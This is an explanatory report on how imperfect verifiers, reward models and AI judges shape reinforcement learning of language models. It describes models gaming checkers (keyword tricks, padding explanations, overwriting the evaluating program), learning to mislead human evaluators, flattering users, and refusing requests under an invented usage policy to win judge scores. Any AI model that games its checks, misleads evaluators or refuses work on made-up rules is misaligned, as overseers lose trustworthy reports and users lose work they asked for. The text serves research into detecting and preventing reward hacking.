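As with proof checkers, a second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If one candidate in 1,000 is right and each check accepts 2% of wrong answers, adding a second independent check raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 5% to 71%. Running the same test suite twice doesn't help, because it accepts the same wrong programs both times.

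### Random errors slow learning

When the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right, the average reward is t for a right answer and f for a wrong one. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is f + (t − f) × the true reward.

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 to right answers with probability t and to wrong answers with probability f, the average reward is f for a wrong answer and f + (t − f) for a right one. The shared f makes no difference in group-relative training, which subtracts the group's average from every reward. The factor t − f weakens the signal. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, instead of 1 more, so training takes longer but still favours right answers.

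In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for a whole training run. In their model, different kinds of answer compete as species do in natural selection, and those with above-average reward become more common. Wrong answers die out if t is greater than f and take over if t is less than f. If the two are equal, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. They found the same dependence on t and f when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards.

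The theory predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, but real training runs end, so slower learning can lower the final score. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, when t − f was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The theory also doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards, as described earlier. In that experiment t was 0.7 and f was 0.3, so under the theory the model should have learned slowly.

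### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's systematic errors depend on something other than correctness, such as a keyword in the answer. A model can learn to use that keyword more often, so the verifier's false positive rate can rise during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an exact checker, which let them compare the flawed reward with the true one throughout training. With the error-free checker, their two models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

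In one experiment, the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned as usual. Because every answer now earned the full reward, training no longer favoured correct answers, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and then made up the output.

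They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if the phrase appeared mostly in worse-than-average answers, but accuracy levelled off if it appeared mostly in better-than-average ones. Rare phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear and did no harm.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the model turned out. Egashira and colleagues used one verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every answer, and the model's progress stalled. They then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction. This version made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the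 model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. A checker that rejected every answer in English turned down almost everything at first. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then got better at arithmetic. A model can only improve this way if it can find a way around the error. If a verifier rejects every answer to questions in some field, the model learns nothing about that field.

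### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, but the train puzzles studied by Helff and colleagues, described earlier, have a flaw that a developer could easily introduce by accident. A model can pass by listing the trains one by one instead of finding a general rule.

To detect this, they gave every train and car a new name and checked the same answer again. A rule such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but an answer that lists trains by their old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the check with new names.

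GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Harder puzzles also led to more shortcuts, with 40 across all models in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for instance by calling a train eastbound if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage concealment, though the disguise might just be a way to meet the prompt's request for a rule.

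GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models trained without verifiable rewards, never took the shortcut. This is weak evidence about the cause, since these models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways. Helff and colleagues also ran a more convincing training experiment, though it covers only one kind of puzzle. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check, and changed nothing else. Around step 250, the first copy began to score higher on the original check than on the renamed puzzles. The second copy's two scores stayed close together throughout.

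### Padding an explanation

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a computer can score an explanation exactly. Each problem has an access policy, a short program that allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can try them all and work out which features mattered. The exact score penalises leaving out a relevant feature or citing an irrelevant one.

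One flawed verifier scored explanations only on whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing irrelevant features never lowered the score, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three would have been enough. On policies the model had not trained on, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

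Another verifier checked only whether the model's "allow" or "block" decision was correct. The model could already decide correctly, so nearly every answer earned the full reward. In 137 of 150 steps, all the answers in the group got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Its true score drifted down to 0.714.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against several other verifiers too. All the runs started from a true score of 0.731, and some verifiers had two runs:

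| Verifier used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one policy rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| 5% random errors in reading each feature | 0.821 |
| 15% random errors | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| 30% random errors | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards relevant ones | 0.692 |
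| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Random errors in the verifier did about as much damage as rewarding padding, because they add up across features. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, the verifier misreads something in about 80% of explanations. But this verifier gave scores below the true ones, so a developer wouldn't mistake the failed run for a success, whereas the verifier that rewarded padding gave almost perfect scores.

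The verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm, even though it misjudged some decisions. It still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and group-relative training depends mostly on the ranking.

In ten further training runs with different software and settings, the sufficiency check always led to a lower true score than exact rewards did, and the drop was clearly larger than chance in seven. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much smaller than the original 0.218. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none held up.

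### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang's experiment is the best evidence that a naturally flawed verifier can be fairly harmless. Zhang preregistered the main questions and analyses before collecting the data. The experiment trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks, with rewards based on the original tests for one copy (about three per task) and on a separate set for the other (about 105 per task). Zhang ran this comparison five times, for 400 steps each.

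Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the weaker tests. But on 292 new tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a gap under 1.5 points would count as small.

The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests and failed the additional ones, and found that the program was definitely wrong in about 48% of them. Many of the others failed because of problems with the additional tests. But the share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow detectably during training, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

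Zhang's result probably differs from the padding result because no single trick would have earned the reward on every problem. Each weak test suite let through different wrong programs, whereas citing more features worked on every access policy and saying "Certainly" worked on every sum. Correct programs also earned just as much as the wrong ones that passed. Exploitation might still appear with larger models or longer training, although Zhang saw no growth when extending training to 800 steps.

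Programming tasks are much riskier when one trick defeats all the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### How much noise is tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python tasks and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. The model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score without reversals when up to 20% were reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim a general threshold, although several later papers cite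 them for a 15% threshold.

Reversing the rewards for a whole group of answers is a particularly mild error. It reverses the direction of every update from the group but keeps their relative sizes. If this happens 20% of the time, the wrong updates cancel part of the right ones, and on average 60% of the signal remains. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for 10% of answers individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 with clean rewards.

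They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run for each judge, but the second run looks a lot like reward hacking. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments with random errors don't model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

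In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined an earlier study in which a mathematics model trained with a supposedly all-wrong answer key scored within 5% of one trained with right answers. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed these and trained on the rest, the model scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

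The wrong answers in this experiment came from the model's own mistakes, so the model was fairly likely to repeat them and earn a reward. For a question with a wrong key, t is zero and f is positive, so by the reasoning of Rad and colleagues, training on that question favours the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 tasks from a dataset of database queries and found that models trained on the uncorrected version were 5 to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

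The two sides therefore tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors partly cancelled out during training. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards the same mistake every time. Before accepting a verifier with a 10% error rate, a developer should find out whether its errors repeat.

Another reason to be careful with claims that models tolerate noise is that they may not hold outside the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard test, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it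 could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't, in general, detect false positives by watching the training run closely unless they have some other source of information about which answers are right.

They compare two situations. In the first, every answer the verifier accepts is right. In the second, some of the accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model changes in the same way and produces the same answers. The complete records of the two runs are therefore identical, and any alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both. Logging more data about the model or its rewards doesn't help. A person who reads the answers can do better by using outside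 knowledge to spot a mistake.

For the same reason, no fix is guaranteed to work. An adjustment that reduces wrong answers that the verifier accepts in one situation might reduce right answers in another, and the developer can't tell from the record which situation they are in.

Moya and colleagues also show that exploitation can reinforce itself, because the reward favours wrong answers more strongly as they make up a larger share of the accepted answers. In a simple simulation, they varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10%, the model became more accurate. At 30%, it improved at first and then got worse, and at 50% it got worse throughout. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

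They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. This setup made hacking very easy, since the model could copy the hint and had already trained on examples of copying. The experiment shows how large the gap between accepted and correct answers can get, but not how often this happens in practice.

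### Auditing a verifier before training

Fuzzing can reveal a verifier's flaws by feeding it many deliberately awkward answers and looking for ones it wrongly accepts. Ray, whose results for code appeared earlier, also fuzzed a mathematics checker that took the first number it found as the answer. The checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced that to 28, and requiring a closer numerical match reduced it to zero. In another test, an automated search found an answer that fooled the flawed checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all of them, far fewer attempts than a model gets in training.

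The false positive rate alone can make a checker look better than it is. One widely used tool in Ray's tests accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A stricter mathematics checker eliminated the false positives of a looser one, but it could read only 76 of 100 answers, while the looser one could read 90. An audit should also include correct answers in many formats.

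Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 50.4% for the verifier that checked only the decision, which is about chance, and 20.8% for the one that ignored padding. They also recorded whether each verifier tended to score explanations too high or too low, because scores that were too high did more damage for the same amount of misranking. These measurements, together with a short trial run to see how often all the rewards in a group were equal, predicted what kind of problem would appear but not how severe it would be.

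For test suites, Zhang used a less demanding audit. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Tasks with more of these failures also tended to produce more false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives. Zhang's audit shows where a model will earn undeserved rewards but not whether those rewards will do harm, and in this experiment they did little harm.

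The renaming test for the train puzzles is an invariance test, which changes something that shouldn't affect whether an answer is right. It doesn't need a reference answer, but it only catches shortcuts that depend on what it changes. A model could list the exact combination of colours and lengths for each eastbound train, and that list would still pass the renaming test. Testing such lists on new trains would catch many of them.

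### Spot checks during training

Audits can miss verifier errors that a model later learns to trigger, so it's also worth checking some accepted answers during training. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The checks have to continue throughout training because the model's answers keep changing.

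A trusted verifier can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on every tenth step and a flawed one on the rest. This mostly fixed the plateaus, but the "python" run still collapsed unless they used the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the models also kept the habits that fooled the flawed checker and combined them with correct reasoning. Once every answer fooled the flawed checker, it no longer provided any signal, and the models learned only from the exact one.

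Moya and colleagues used spot checks to adjust the training. When an audit found a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted, their method made such answers less likely without changing the overall acceptance rate, so right answers became more common. On the digit task, this raised accuracy on new prompts from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The method's guarantee assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer and that the audits cover every kind of accepted error, but the result from auditing a quarter suggests that partial audits can be enough in practice.

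Changing the training algorithm without adding information about which answers are correct has worked less well. Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong answer keys, including one designed to correct for known error rates. None did noticeably better than the basic method, and all scored over 3 points lower than the basic method did with clean data. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

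Spot checks also need a trustworthy way to judge the sampled answers. A calculator is enough for arithmetic, but checking one of the legal reviews described earlier would require an expert to read hundreds of pages, and the expert could still be wrong.

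## How do human and AI judges differ from an exact checker?

Nobody can write an exact checker for most of the tasks people give a language model, such as summarising a report or giving medical advice. Developers train models for these tasks using judgements from people, or from other models that imitate people. These judges can assess far more kinds of work than an exact checker can, but they make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

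### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the first output is 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. If the first output scores one point higher, this probability is about 73%. The generator then trains on the scores, much as it would on an exact checker's verdicts.

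Training uses a reward model because it needs more verdicts than people can supply. One small run in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used 76,800 responses. At three minutes each, one person would need 3,840 hours to judge them. Yang, Fu and colleagues add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that reviewing takes more effort as models write longer chains of reasoning, and that on tasks near the limit of human expertise, people may need a model's help even to find the errors.

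Many developers now skip the human comparisons and prompt a general-purpose language model to judge instead, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). Both this model and a reward model are learned judges.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model keeps optimising a reward model's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They used this model to label which output was better in each of 100,000 pairs, trained and tested smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

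The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary output, and its square (the KL divergence) is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the peak comes at the best of about 150 samples, it takes about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d, but it moves the model much further from its starting point.

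Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

The fall can't be explained by independent bell-curve noise added to the true score, because choosing high scores would then always help a little, as in the calculation by Reddy M and Karmakar described earlier. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different form or that some other effect contributed. One possibility is that optimisation finds unusual outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

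Later work found the same pattern in methods that train the generator directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a new law that explains 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments. But all three studies used a model's judgements as the true score, so they show how one model's judgement diverges from another's.

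### Persuading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

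After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
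| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they missed the errors.

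Other researchers have often cited these results as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that. They found that the reward models were not given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The generator was given such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Wen's team told them that limiting the information was part of the design and reflects how people evaluate in practice. But their published paper doesn't mention this choice, and the human evaluators did have the passage.

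Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passage, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They blame the missing text for the original result, but their follow-up test only partly supports this. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and the reward hacking didn't return, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming task, where the original training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

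The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to sound convincing, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes this.

### How reliable are learned judges?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language models. On one set of comparisons, the models agreed with human experts 79 to 85% of the time when the experts had named a winner. On another set, where one answer was objectively better, the models' accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the first set and twentieth on the second, so developers need to test a judge on the kind of work it will grade.

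An AI judge's agreement with human labels can mislead if it is measured on a small sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time.

Learned judges are also inconsistent. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge shown the same item again gave the same verdict 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Averaging repeated verdicts from one judge reduces the random variation but not its biases. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but favoured answers in a particular position. For Qwen 3 8B, one position won 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. But none of the 21 judges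 showed much preference for longer answers, a common problem in 2023.

These figures are for ordinary answers. Learned judges can do much worse on unusual ones, even when they are given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges trained on such responses accepted almost none of them.

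To identify which of these tricks a model learns first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a model gives 256 responses per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The model should learn the more common trick first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the other. This calculation identified the trick learned first in all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in six.

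One comparison suggests that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may not show how well it resists exploitation. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a successful trick may be the only rewarded answer in its group and so be reinforced very strongly.

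However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training. Without that, the tricks appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the model didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

### People, learned judges and exact checkers compared

Learned judges are popular largely because they are cheap. Wen and colleagues paid an evaluator $1.50 or $3 for each verdict on a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A language model could read the same passage for 0.08 to 2.5 cents at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list. Judges that reason before giving a score cost more, and in training they can use as much computing power as the generator.

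| | People | Learned judges | Exact checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verdict | Dollars for a few minutes' work, far more for an expert's full review | Often a few cents or less | Often negligible, but very high for some proofs |
| Errors | Accepted 30 to 47% of wrong outputs in Wen and colleagues' study, and 48 to 70% after the models had trained | Wrong on 4 to 36% of Norman and colleagues' objective comparisons | None relative to the specification, unless the checker has a bug |
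| Consistency | Differs between people and with the time available | 86% with itself and 76% between judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Same verdict every time under the same limits |
| Finding and exploiting errors | Flattery and false evidence can work, but testing people is slow | Anyone with access can try thousands of tricks automatically | A generator can exploit gaps in the specification, and developers can close the ones they find |
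| What it can notice | Anything the person understands, including problems nobody expected | Some unexpected problems, if the prompt leaves room for them | Only what the specification covers |

The error rates come from different tasks, so they don't show whether people or learned judges are more accurate overall.

### Noticing what nobody specified

People can object to an answer for a reason that no one thought of in advance. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve did this when they saw impossibly high scores and realised that the scoring program was at fault. The program couldn't have detected the fault, because it had applied its own rules correctly.

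In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

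Human judgement therefore helped cause the problem and was also the only warning of it. Users gave good ratings to single answers that pleased them, while the testers had spent a long time with the model and could compare it with earlier versions. The testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong, which made their objection easy to overrule. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns like these even when the measurements look good.

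A sillier case shows the same ability. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures, and that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed the reward only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Employees noticed that the new model kept mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it for programming. A test for goblin mentions is easy to write now, but no one would have thought to write one beforehand.

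People can only object to what they see and understand. The goblins were obvious to anyone who used the model, but people may miss a subtle error in a long proof or a large program.

### Do better judges close the gap?

If weak judges are easy to exploit, developers could use stronger ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

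One study compared two AI judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. When a model trained with the weaker judge, its reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close together.

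They also looked at the criteria that each judge had recently started to credit, to see what the model was learning. With the weaker judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted something that was merely on the same topic.

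Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, match the panel's. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the more accurate judge was still improving at the end. The more accurate judge clearly helped, though there was only one training run for each combination of judge and subject.

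The rubric was a separate problem. When the panel members used the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had made answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and it is much harder to list everything an answer should avoid. The model could therefore earn a higher score by adding more claims, some of them false, and even a perfect judge would reward these answers if it followed the same rubric. The stronger judge more than halved the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it.

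The panel is also made of models, so it could miss the same errors as the judges it evaluates. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members agree with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other. This is a reason to trust the panel on the answers they tested, but optimisation can lead a model to produce answers unlike any of those.

This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which treated the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge from the rubric study, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Generators trained with judges that scored immediately soon showed the usual pattern of a rising judge score and a falling reference score. With judges that reasoned first, the reference score rose too, which looked like success.

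When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the generator was also fooling the reference judge. It refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment explaining why the refusal was appropriate. A person who had asked for a story would have seen at once that they hadn't received one. Liu and colleagues had already added instructions to the judge's prompt to guard against answers written to win high scores, but these didn't prevent the trick from working. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked ahead of several much stronger models.

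So a high score from a stronger model isn't enough to show that a better judge has closed the gap. The experiment by Plesner and colleagues described earlier is a more independent comparison, because they measured the results with program tests. The larger of their two judges produced a much better model than the smaller one, so better judges can bring real improvements, at least in programming. For medical advice or creative writing, researchers have no such tests and must rely on people to find the tricks that every available model misses.

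## Which tasks lack a cheap and sound verifier?

A task can lack such a verifier for four main reasons. People may not agree on what a good answer is. Finding out whether an answer is right may take years or a lot of money. A check may prove failure but not success. The system may be able to influence the measurement used to judge it. Many tasks have more than one of these problems.

### No agreed specification

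Yang and colleagues point to creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be valid and the quality of an outcome depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences.

Two teachers can agree on the merits of two essays but disagree about which is better, because they weigh those merits differently. Suppose both give essay A 9 out of 10 for argument and 5 for style, and essay B 6 and 9. One teacher counts argument for 70% of the mark and style for 30%, so essay A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. With the opposite weights, the other teacher prefers essay B by 8.1 to 6.2. Neither has made a mistake, so further checking can't settle which essay is better. The school could fix the weights, but a model trained on those marks would learn to satisfy the school's formula, whether or not readers liked the result. A program can check the word count and whether the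 cited sources exist, but a dull essay can pass both tests.

Policy advice is also hard to verify. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike doubts that we have a good way to tell which economic policies are good. Given enough time, economists can measure how a rent cap affects rents and construction, but voters will still disagree about how much new housing to give up to protect existing tenants.

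### Answers that come late or cost a lot

Whether a drug prevents deaths is a well-defined question, but answering it can require a large trial. If the drug lowers the death rate from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and it might have to follow them for years. That trial gives one verdict, whereas training a model can take tens of thousands. Earlier in drug development, a formal specification is also missing. Reddy M and Karmakar give "this drug target is promising" as an example of a claim that nobody yet knows how to translate into a formal statement.

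A ten-year forecast is easy to check, but only after ten years. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Honest forecasts therefore score better on average, but the overconfident forecaster still has a 70% chance of doing better on any single question like this one. A fair comparison therefore requires many forecasts as well as many years.

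Reddy M and Karmakar propose a way around the delay. A reward model predicts how each claim will turn out, the generator trains on those predictions, and real outcomes correct the reward model as they arrive. They tried this on programming tasks, where running the code gives the real outcome immediately. When the generator trained against a fixed reward model, its predicted reward rose while its real reward fell by 90%. When real outcomes for 10% of the work kept updating the reward model, the real reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. But if real outcomes took ten years to arrive, developers would have replaced the generator long before the corrections came.

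### One-sided checks

As explained earlier, a working attack proves that a program has a flaw, but a failed search for attacks proves very little.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes what this is like for a maintainer. The programmer pancake maintains radare2, a tool of over a million lines of code for analysing compiled programs. It had been through years of fuzzing and other automated analysis, and early in 2026 pancake fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak had found. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem, so pancake could test every one, and found no false positives. Each report was easy to confirm, but the lack of known bugs after the earlier repairs had been much weaker evidence that few bugs remained than it seemed.

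Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. If two independent searches find 40 flaws each and 10 of those flaws appear in both, each search found a quarter of what the other did. Each has probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which implies about 160 in total. Together they have found 70, so about 90 remain. If they share 24, the estimate drops to about 67 in total, with about 11 still to find.

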